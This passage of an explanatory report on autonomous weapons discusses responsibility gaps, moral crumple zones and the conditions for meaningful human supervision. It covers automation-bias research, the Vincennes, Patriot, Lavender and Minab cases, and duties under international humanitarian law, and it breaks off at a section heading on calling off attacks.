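People blame a drunk driver for a death as well as for the drinking, although the driver never meant to hit anyone. The official who hid the results is responsible for the eleven passengers' deaths in the same way. This comparison answers a possible reply from Sparrow, that the people at fault are guilty only of carelessness and nobody is responsible for the killing itself. An equally dishonest official whose weapon happened to hit nothing escapes such blame, which may seem odd. Moral philosophers have long argued over this kind of luck, which arises with any dangerous activity.

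Only the two rows with nobody at fault remain unresolved. Even if a force deploys a weapon carefully, an error rate of 0.1% gives it about a 63% chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 engagements. Its leaders therefore know that someone will probably die wrongly, though they cannot know who. If the attacks were necessary and no feasible precaution would have prevented the mistake, the leaders were not negligent in accepting that risk.

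An unforeseeable failure can also be blameless only for a short time. Once engineers find the defective part, everyone who launches another munition from the same batch knows of the defect. A force that investigates slowly, or not at all, can be culpable for the strike on the second bus even though it was not to blame for the first strike.

Artillery shells and aircraft bombs also have hidden defects and known rates of error, so none of this is unique to autonomous weapons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* likewise rejects the responsibility gap and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Autonomous weapons may cause more such deaths, however, because thousands of them can run the same faulty program.

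### How individuals avoid blame, and how operators absorb it

Talk of shared responsibility can make people feel less responsible. Royakkers and Olsthoorn cite the psychologist Albert Bandura, who listed spreading responsibility as one way people free themselves from their own moral standards. Filler describes how software could encourage this. One person supplies data, another checks a confidence score and a third confirms a recommendation, so each can feel like a technician. Filler compares the process to a "moral car wash", from which leaders emerge feeling that the system authorised the killing.

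On Miller's account, sharing responsibility with more people does not reduce anyone's own responsibility. If two people drown a third, each is fully a murderer. He would allow institutions or units to face criminal liability alongside their guilty members, with commanders generally liable to heavier punishment than subordinates. People who failed to stop or report the wrongdoing could also be liable.

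The danger is greater in practice, where an inquiry may find that "the system failed" and stop. Filler's remedy is to make each accepted risk and design shortcut traceable to an identifiable person. If an official signed the decision to stop after 60 trials, an inquiry can ask that official why. It will still need to examine the deadlines and budgets behind the decision, since a junior official may have signed what a minister demanded.

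Blame can also fall on the person with the least power. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash and protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator of an automated system may take the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers.

The pattern appeared in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the software had failed to identify her correctly as a pedestrian and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was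 at fault, but no one else in the case faced a criminal penalty.

An operator supervising an autonomous weapon could be held liable for a wrongful killing despite having done nothing wrong. Filler notes the fear that fast systems will leave humans liable but unable, in practice, to intervene, while senior leaders plead ignorance. Royakkers and Olsthoorn doubt that anyone can reasonably blame an operator whose role has shrunk to monitoring. They also report Leveringhaus's reply that operators must still take adequate steps to learn the relevant facts, and may be negligent if they rely on a machine that endangers innocent people.

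These views are compatible if an operator's blame depends on what that operator could do. In one of Miller's cases, an operator can stop a weapon that is defending against a mass of attacking aircraft, but fails to do so when the rules require it. That operator is responsible. In the other, a single attacker approaches near civilians, and the operator has a button to press but no time to form a reliable judgement. Here, Miller looks for responsibility among the commanders who decided to deploy the weapon. Blaming an operator is fair only if they have the time, information and real authority to use the button, and people who install a supervisor without these are at fault themselves.

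### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that public reactions will not reliably correct these distortions. In the most relevant study, *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a case based on Sparrow's, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who had worked with it. They also strongly wanted wrongdoing to be punished, a desire that a responsibility gap would leave unsatisfied.

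People can blame even a harmless-looking machine that they have met in person. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 40 American students play a game with a humanoid robot, which wrongly scored their performance and denied them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held the robot accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than a person but more accountable than a vending machine.

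*AI in the Sky* (Bertram Malle and colleagues, 2019) reports three surveys about a military dilemma in which a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence had to decide whether to attack a terrorist compound at the risk of killing a child. Only 51% of respondents were comfortable judging the drone morally, compared with 72% for the artificial intelligence. Among those who were comfortable, more than 80% thought the strike should go ahead, regardless of which of the three was deciding, but they blamed humans and machines differently. The researchers attribute this difference to people readily seeing a pilot, but seldom a machine, as part of a chain of command, which can justify a decision.

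Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed whichever had erred more. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. This is a small example of the crumple zone, and it differs from Kneer and Christen's finding that the presence of a machine partly excused the humans. The two studies concern different activities and different human roles, so the public could either excuse soldiers or single them out for blame, depending on how people hear the story.

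Most of this evidence comes from short fictional cases, so it may not predict how bereaved families or courts would assign blame. The fact that most people blame a drone also doesn't show that a drone can deserve blame. The results are more useful as a guide to incentives. In a laboratory experiment by Till Feier and colleagues (2022), people who delegated a harmful decision to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who delegated it to another person. If the same is true of generals and ministers, using an autonomous weapon for an attack may protect them from blame as well as soldiers from danger.

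## What a human needs in order to supervise a weapon

An operator who has a stop button but no time to form a judgement is not supervising the weapon. A promise to keep a human in or on the loop therefore means little until the armed force decides what that person will know, how long she will have to judge and what she may do.

Official wording mostly does not specify what a human needs in order to supervise a weapon. According to NDTV, American policy requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and drafts from the UN expert group call for human judgement and control suited to the context.

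### Five conditions

Suppose the operator of the loitering munition that struck the bus keeps her radio link this time, and the munition needs her approval before it attacks. Its software marks a vehicle on the road as armoured and prompts her to confirm. She can supervise this attack only if five conditions are met.

- She knows the weapon and the place. She has learned that the software sometimes confuses buses with armoured vehicles, and that buses use this road in the morning.
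- She has time to look at the picture, compare it with what she knows and ask a colleague if she is unsure.
- She may refuse on her own authority, and nobody can overrule her simply by pressing the button in her place.
- Her means of stopping the attack works, even under jamming and in the last seconds.
- Nobody pushes her to approve. If her superiors question every refusal and no approvals, she will soon learn which answer causes less trouble.

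Some of these conditions depend on people other than the operator. Miller points out that engineers must design the technology so that a trained person can use it competently, and that the armed force must design the operator's role so that she can exercise moral judgement responsibly. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) links the ability to intervene and deactivate with two further requirements, that the weapon be predictable and that there be limits on its task, targets, surroundings, duration and movement. An operator can hardly know the weapon she supervises if its behaviour is unpredictable.

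All five conditions have to hold at once. If each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold in 59% of cases. In practice the conditions tend to fail together, because a large enemy attack leaves less time, increases pressure and brings jamming.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to define more exactly what makes human control "meaningful". The most influential attempt is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They start by observing that a person can be in the loop and control nothing, like someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. They borrow from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that a person controls an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person has made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven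 apply this idea to people and machines working together, and arrive at two conditions for meaningful control.

Under the condition they call tracking, the whole system, including its human members, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One test is to ask what would have happened if the facts had been different. The munition did not track the commander's reasons, because it dived at a bus full of civilians just as it would have dived at an armoured vehicle, although she had a decisive reason to spare the bus.

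No machine tracks such reasons directly. Miller argues that software can only follow physical stand-ins for moral requirements, and gives the example of an instruction to shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light blue uniforms who are not close to other bipeds. This works as long as the stand-in picks out the same people as the moral requirement. It fails when an enemy soldier in light blue drops to his knees to surrender with his rifle still on its strap.

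The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in the weapon's design or use must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. An officer who signs for a weapon without reading the test results meets only half of this condition, as does an engineer who knows the software well but believes its use is entirely someone else's concern.

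The account distinguishes controlling a weapon from watching it. The US Navy's Captor mine could satisfy both conditions with no human in the loop, if officers who knew its error rate laid it where only hostile submarines were likely to pass. A tired operator who approves every request may satisfy neither condition, even though she sees each target before it is struck.

Critics can ask whose reasons count. A weapon that massacred prisoners on a brutal officer's orders would track his reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven exclude such cases by counting only *relevant moral* reasons, but identifying those reasons then requires another theory or the law. They also don't specify how reliably a weapon must respond. A munition that misidentifies 0.5% of its targets tracks its commander's reasons nearly all the time, and somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough. For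 this reason, Miller treats control as a matter of degree. In his view, whether the remaining control is acceptable depends on factors such as the quality of the sensor data and the stakes, which might include a country's survival.

### Ten weapons and one operator

Time is the easiest of the five conditions to calculate. Suppose one operator supervises 10 weapons, each of which requests 12 engagements an hour, and a proper review takes 60 seconds. The reviews need

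10 × 12 × 60 = 7,200 seconds

of attention, or two hours of work in every hour. The operator cannot do it. If she never looked away from the screen, she would have 30 seconds for each request. If she can concentrate for 40 minutes in an hour, she has 20.

The armed force can solve this problem in three ways.

| Solution | One hour's work | What the force gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer engagements | One operator reviews at most 60 requests, six from each weapon | Half the attacks, including some on targets that then escape |
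| More reviewers | Three or four operators share 120 requests | Most of the saving in staff |
| Limits set in advance | One operator spends three minutes on each weapon's area, target type and mission length | A human look at each target |

Two reviewers would be enough only if each request arrived just as one of them became free, but requests in battle come in clusters. If requests arrived at random, and reviews varied widely around an average of 60 seconds, a request would have a 44% chance of waiting with three reviewers and 17% with four, according to the formula telephone engineers use for queues. Each reviewer also needs a working link to the weapon, so extra staff don't help when the enemy jams the link.

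A force can combine the methods. Approving 10 sets of limits at three minutes each takes half an hour, which leaves the operator time to review 30 of the 120 engagements individually. Choosing those 30 is difficult. If the software refers only the cases it rates as doubtful, she will never see a bus that it confidently classifies as an armoured vehicle. If she sees a random quarter of the requests, she may discover that the software misclassifies buses, but three-quarters of its mistakes will go ahead in the meantime.

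The easiest response is to keep all the attacks and the single operator, and let the reviews become shorter. This can happen without anyone announcing it or even deciding on it, because a human still formally approves every engagement.

### Trusting the machine too much

An operator with 20 seconds to decide will rely heavily on the software's output. The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias. Psychologists have studied it in cockpits and hospitals for decades, and a few experiments now examine it in decisions about force.

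The largest study is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, they received advice that they were told came from a human analyst or an AI system, and they could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser sounded.

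Experience with AI made the clearest difference. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers resemble these participants, a short introductory course could make them worse supervisors than no course would. But the participants were members of the public who faced no danger and whose mistakes killed nobody, so soldiers may behave differently.

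Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions to kill more directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), which reports two experiments with 558 participants in all. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the aftermath of drone strikes, so that they would take the task seriously. Each participant then saw a rapid series of aerial pictures marked as showing enemies or civilians, saw one of them again without its mark, and had to say which it showed. After a robot gave its assessment, the participant could change the answer and then decided whether to fire a missile.

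The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they reversed their answers in about 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Some of this deference was reasonable, since the pictures had appeared only briefly and people had good reason to doubt their memories. But participants had no way to find out how reliable the robot was, and neither does an operator who has never seen a weapon's test results.

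Training may not remove the problem. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, while the others scored 85%. The trial was small and did not involve weapons, but the participants were professionals working in their own field, with more than ten minutes for each case.

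Rare mistakes are also hard to spot because people miss more of what they seldom see, even when no machine is involved. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images, similar to airport baggage scans, missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A munition that misidentifies 0.5% of its targets makes an average of one mistake in every 200 requests for approval. An operator reviewing 60 requests an hour would see a mistake about every three hours and twenty minutes, after an average of 199 requests she was right to approve.

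The reviewer is there to catch the machine's mistakes, and the value of review depends on how many she catches, even if accepting the advice of a machine that is usually right is sensible most of the time. The earlier invented example assumed that she catches 60%. The original weapon would kill 15 civilians by mistake in 1,000 engagements. If the delay from reviewing those engagements led to two soldiers' deaths, review would save more people than it killed only if she caught more than about 13% of the mistakes. With the more accurate machine, which would kill three civilians, she would have to catch more than 67%. As weapons improve, reviewers must therefore catch a larger share of mistakes that they see less often.

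An armed force can test an operator's supervision by inserting false requests into her training, some of them showing buses, and counting how many she approves. A force that claims its operators supervise a weapon ought to know that number.

### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

The best-known failure of supervision at sea happened even though the ship's combat system gave correct information. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter. The captain ordered two missiles fired at it, killing all 290 people on board.

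Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that the aircraft had been climbing and sending a civilian signal, but members of the crew had reported that it was descending towards them and sending a military one. Fogarty concluded that stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit their expectations might have played a major part. The captain, who was also directing a gun battle, had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

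The crew would have done better to believe their computer, although critics of autonomous weapons sometimes cite the case as an example of blind trust in one. The case supports the view that machines could make fewer mistakes than frightened people. It also shows that accurate data are of little use to people who cannot absorb them. The large displays did not show at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing. Later analysts have suggested that the system gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant American aircraft that really was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received correct data for the American aircraft.

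Trust in automation contributed to deaths during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is an American system that uses radar to find incoming missiles and aircraft and fires missiles at them. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

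A British board of inquiry found several causes. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery was working without its usual communications, so its crew could not easily check with anyone else. Their training had focused on reacting quickly to generic threats and had covered too little about recognising false alarms. Of the five conditions, the crew had a working means of holding fire and formal authority to use it, but lacked the knowledge and the time.

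Ten days later a Patriot battery destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes the case in *Army of None* (2018). Commanders had responded to the Tornado's loss by keeping launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, officers ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired at once, without an order to fire. Keeping the launchers on standby had put humans back in charge, but they did not fully understand what their command would do.

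The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised a largely automatic operating procedure and operators who had learned to trust the software. It also calculated that the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, because coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties over an area with about 60 Patriot units. Even a very rare fault was therefore likely to kill someone. The board noted that the Patriots had succeeded against all nine ballistic missiles they engaged, and a slower procedure might have let some of those through.

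### Twenty seconds for each name

Aegis and Patriot did not have to deal with thousands of targets, but Israeli intelligence did, according to an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham that the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that reportedly ranked people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to armed groups. They told him it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had checked a sample of several hundred, found that about 10% were mistakes, and then let officers use the list widely.

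One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male, and that he had "zero added-value as a human". If his account and the reported figures are right, checking the whole list took about 206 hours of work, and around 3,700 of the people on it did not belong there. Spending an hour on each name would have taken about 20 analysts a year of work. The army could have found that many analysts, but the list would not have been ready in the first weeks of the war.

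The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that its information systems are only tools for analysts. It also said that analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers under pressure might only glance at a target that the rules require them to examine. Neither the testimony of six anonymous officers nor a statement of the rules can establish how common that was. Logs showing how long officers looked at each name, and how often they rejected one, would help to establish it.

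### What inquiries have established about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Many news reports have linked the strike to artificial intelligence, but people had chosen the target beforehand, so the missiles were not acting as autonomous weapons.

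In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out the strike, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The building was clearly identifiable as a school, and the mission found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, had not adequately verified it and had acted recklessly, which made the attack a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court's. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

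The Pentagon began its own full investigation in March and has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in mid-October that advisers to the defence secretary planned to withhold the report until after the elections. Officials said the investigation was ongoing, but some of those involved said it had been nearly complete for months.

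Its findings are known only through unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), they described preventable failures that included outdated intelligence, hurried planning, cuts in civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as military. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, had recorded them in a separate system. Some staff reportedly expected Maven, Palantir's software for gathering intelligence and helping to plan strikes, to detect outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence that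 its software had caused the error.

Other unnamed sources disagree about the role of software. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, and that a computer comparing old and new satellite images might have found the school. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) recounts that sources told CNN in July that the targeting platform had contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officers had ignored them for "expediency". By this account, staff paid the software too little attention, while Bloomberg's officials thought staff had trusted it too much. Both could be true of different people, or of different parts of the program.

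No published inquiry has established that AI caused the strike or contributed to it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not show that a system decided on its own to attack the school, and the admiral in charge says that humans kept the final authority. Maven was used in the campaign, but its part in this error remains an allegation by officials whose report nobody outside the government has been able to check.

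American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or one every 86 seconds on average. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, people familiar with the Pentagon review say that Maven had helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the civilian-harm teams looked at the site. If they are right, humans approved the target without the knowledge or time that supervision requires, which could also have happened if they had used paper maps instead of Maven.

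### Control before launch

Defenders of autonomous weapons can draw a good argument from these cases. If last-minute approval is so often hurried and badly informed, people might protect civilians better by controlling a weapon before launch. A planner with several hours can study a map, check bus timetables and consult a lawyer, then confine the munition to a stretch of road, a two-hour period and a single type of vehicle. These limits still apply when an operator is tired at the end of a shift or when jamming cuts the link to the weapon.

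The Tornado's loss supports this argument. Another minute might have helped the Patriot crew, but narrower classification rules, written before the war for the missiles Iraq might use, could have prevented the false alarm. The ICRC also regards limits on time, place and target as part of human control. It considers the type of target perhaps the most important factor, because its ethical concerns are most acute when a weapon attacks people.

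But advance limits protect people only against what the planner foresaw, and her picture of the road goes out of date while the weapon is flying. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter the munition's area at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that at least one arrives during a mission lasting *T* hours is

1 − e^(−T/2)

which is 8% for a ten-minute mission, 39% for an hour and 78% for three hours. The planner may have been quite right that the road was empty. A three-hour mission would still probably meet a civilian vehicle, and everything would then depend on whether the software recognised it.

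Short missions therefore replace much of the review that a human would otherwise have to do, but a munition that must return or destroy itself after ten minutes finds fewer targets. A planner can instead set the weapon to stop attacking whenever it loses contact, which would have saved the passengers on the bus. However, an enemy who knows about this setting can disarm the weapon with a jammer.

Planners cannot predict when enemy soldiers will surrender or when a family will take shelter beside a parked tank. An operator who is watching and has a working link can react to such events, even ones the planner never thought of. She needs time to handle these exceptions, but she does not have to review every engagement. A sensible division of work has the planner settle everything that can be decided in advance, so that the operator is free to deal with the rest. Where nobody can watch, the limits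 have to be narrow enough that an unforeseen change would rarely put anyone in the weapon's path.

An approval can also become outdated long before launch. Commercial satellite images showed that walls separated the school at Minab from the military area by about 2017, but the database still listed the site as military in 2026. An armed force that relies on control in advance needs expiry dates on its approvals of both targets and missions. If every entry on the target list had lapsed after a year unless someone confirmed it from new pictures, an analyst would have had to look at the playground several times before the war began to keep the site on the list.

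## What international humanitarian law requires before and during an attack

Armed forces already have legal duties to check what they are about to attack, and some of these duties continue after launch. Most are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. Its drafters did not plan for software that finds its own targets. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly affirmed that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons, but states disagree about what it requires.

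In a hypothetical attack, a commander wants to destroy the radars of an enemy air-defence battery, but she does not know where they are because their crews move them every few hours. She plans to launch a loitering munition that will search 20 square kilometres of farmland for two hours and dive at the first vehicle that matches its profile of a radar vehicle. A village of 400 people lies inside the area. The operator will have a video link unless the enemy jams it.

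### Reviewing the weapon

The state's duties begin long before an attack. Article 36 requires a party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Defence ministries usually give this task to lawyers, who depend on engineers for the facts. The article does not prescribe a method or an acceptable error rate, and states need not publish the results.

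A weapon fails the review if it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that it cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or that its effects cannot be limited as IHL requires. Reviewers can measure how far an artillery shell lands from its aiming point, but for the munition they must also find out which objects its software will identify as a radar vehicle.

The ICRC's December 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that some autonomous weapons are already unlawful on this ground. If users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, they launch it without knowing what it will strike. According to the paper, this probably rules out weapons that keep learning after launch and swarms whose joint behaviour nobody can predict.

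This is convincing for a weapon that could change its own targets in flight, but less so for one that behaved consistently in thousands of realistic trials, even if nobody can explain its inner workings, because a commander mainly needs to know what the weapon will hit. States argued over this in the Geneva expert group's last session, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Australia wanted weapons to be "adequately" predictable and explainable. Britain pointed out that neither term has a distinct legal meaning.

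Good test results can also mislead reviewers. The ICRC notes that weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime because enemies hack, deceive and jam them. Mexico and Ukraine therefore wanted to require realistic simulations, while Britain would have required simulations only where other tests were not enough.

Software also changes after the review. Suppose lawyers approved the munition when it homed on radar signals, but enemy crews then learned to switch their radars off, and the manufacturer issued an update that recognises a silent radar vehicle by its shape. The ICRC says that a state must review a weapon again when a change affects how it selects or engages targets. Britain proposed a second review for changes with a "material impact" on those functions. The group's final report left the matter out. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations transcript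 *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, France named reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, and the United States said the group needed more time on them. Without an agreed rule, a force could launch a weapon that works quite differently from the one its lawyers examined.

### Advice, training and command

Three other articles of the Protocol require states to prepare their forces for the decision to attack. Under Article 82, states must make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. Under Article 83, they must teach the law to their forces. Under Article 87, they must require commanders to prevent breaches and to suppress and report any that occur.

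None of these articles requires a lawyer to approve each attack. The commander decides, and the adviser helps her apply the law to the facts. With a piloted drone, she can call the adviser when something unexpected appears on the screen. She may not have that chance after the munition is launched, so the adviser has to consider beforehand what it might encounter in two hours. To do this properly, the adviser has to know how its sensors work. Training has to change too, because an operator who has learned only which buttons to press cannot tell when the weapon is outside the conditions its reviewers assumed.

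Article 87 covers members of the armed forces under a commander's command and other persons under her control. It requires her to stop an operator if she learns that he is about to launch a munition outside the approved area. It does not directly apply if the munition itself is likely to strike the wrong vehicle, because a munition is not a person and cannot commit a breach. Her duties then come from the rules on planning and carrying out attacks. Whether she could also face criminal charges is a separate question.

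### Distinguishing a radar vehicle from a lorry

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

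The commander must apply this test to a vehicle that no one on her side has found yet, whereas a soldier with a rocket launcher can see his target. The ICRC explains that this is easier for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, because their status seldom changes between launch and strike. Other objects become targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A munition that searches for buses could not detect whether a bus was in military or civilian use.

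Radar vehicles are therefore among the easier targets, but the software can still mistake something else for one, and how often it does so depends heavily on the surroundings. Suppose it recognises 90% of radar vehicles and wrongly matches 1% of civilian lorries and vans. If the weapon passes four radar vehicles and 200 civilian ones, it will make on average 3.6 correct matches and 2 false ones, so the first vehicle it strikes has roughly a 36% chance of being civilian. If it passes only 10 civilian vehicles, the chance falls to about 3%.

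The weapons review alone therefore cannot make the attack lawful. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. On the ICRC's reading, the commander would breach this rule if she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger the munition, or if she did not know what else might trigger it. She could not lawfully launch with 200 lorries on the road, but whether she could with 10 is less clear, since no article sets a percentage threshold.

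Targeting people raises harder problems than targeting vehicles. IHL protects enemy soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and their status can change within seconds. The ICRC doubts that a target profile could cover all the ways people surrender. States disagree about some of them. Belgium and France, for example, treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

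The munition is designed to detect a radar vehicle, which may have a crew inside. If the crew climbed out with their hands up, an operator watching the video could call off the strike, whereas the software would still classify the target as a radar vehicle. The vehicle would remain a military objective, but the attackers would have to take account of the surrendering crew beside it, who would be protected.

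### Proportionality without a known location

A strike on a lawful target can still be illegal. Article 51 prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Whoever plans or decides on the attack must make this comparison beforehand. In the *Galić* case in 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. No rule sets the number of civilian deaths that would be excessive for a strike on one radar.

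Planners can estimate how many people will be near a known building when a bomb hits it. The commander cannot make that estimate for a vehicle that might be anywhere in the area. Suppose the munition endangers everyone within 50 metres of the point it hits. If the 400 villagers were spread evenly over the 20 square kilometres, an average of 0.16 people would be within range. If they all stayed in a village covering 0.2 square kilometres, the average would still be about 0.16. But a strike in the middle of the village would endanger about 16 people, and a strike in the fields would endanger nobody.

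The ICRC says users must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. It therefore rejects relying on the average, which would let a commander launch without worrying about the village. She would have to ask whether destroying one radar is worth endangering 16 villagers. If not, she must keep the munition out of the village. An exclusion zone reaching 50 metres beyond the houses would remove only about 1.4% of the search area.

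The ICRC's reading protects villagers better, but the treaty does not clearly settle the matter. Article 51 refers to the harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, which could be read as the expected value of the harm. Lawyers also disagree about where one attack ends and another begins. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that starts when a human activates the weapon, but acknowledges that others take different views.

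There is a similar dispute about military advantage, the other side of the comparison. Several states, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this within limits, and its example is close to the commander's case. A force that sends munitions against several radars to break an air-defence system may count each radar's contribution to that result. One radar vehicle is then worth much more than it would be alone, so the law permits more civilian harm in destroying it. However, the ICRC insists that an "attack as a whole" must have definite limits, so the commander cannot count the advantage of winning the war.

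The harm also includes indirect effects she can reasonably foresee. If the radar vehicle is parked beside the transformer that supplies a hospital, she must count the patients who would suffer without power. The munition might detect the vehicle there an hour after she made her assessment.

### Precautions before launch

Even when the target is lawful and the expected harm proportionate, Article 57 requires precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and they must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military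 considerations into account.

Because nobody has found the vehicle yet, the commander cannot verify it as a target. She must instead compare the munition's target profile with its test results, and check the area using all the information reasonably available to her. If her pictures of the farmland are an hour old at launch, they will be three hours old by the end of the mission. A shorter search or a drone that kept sending new pictures would reduce this problem. The circumstances may not permit a specific warning to the villagers, because it might prompt the radar crew to leave.

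Her choice of weapon is also a precaution. According to the ICRC, an attacker cannot excuse a missing precaution on the grounds that an autonomous weapon made it impossible, if another feasible weapon would have allowed it. If she also has a piloted drone that could find and destroy the radar, she may have to use it, because its pilot could look at the vehicle before firing. The drone may not be a feasible alternative if the air defences would shoot it down.

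This rule can also favour autonomous weapons. If the only other way to destroy the radar were to shell the whole area, the munition would probably endanger fewer civilians, and Article 57 would support its use. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate similarly said at the September meeting that autonomous weapons could greatly reduce the negative effects of using force. Whether that is true depends on how well a particular weapon performs in a particular place, but nothing in IHL rules it out.

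Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Operations include more than attacks, so this duty covers activities such as gathering intelligence and keeping target databases current. It applies to the force that left a school on a list of military sites for years, as well as to the officer who approved the strike. For the munition, it means somebody should monitor the search area for the full two hours if they can.

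### Calling off the attack

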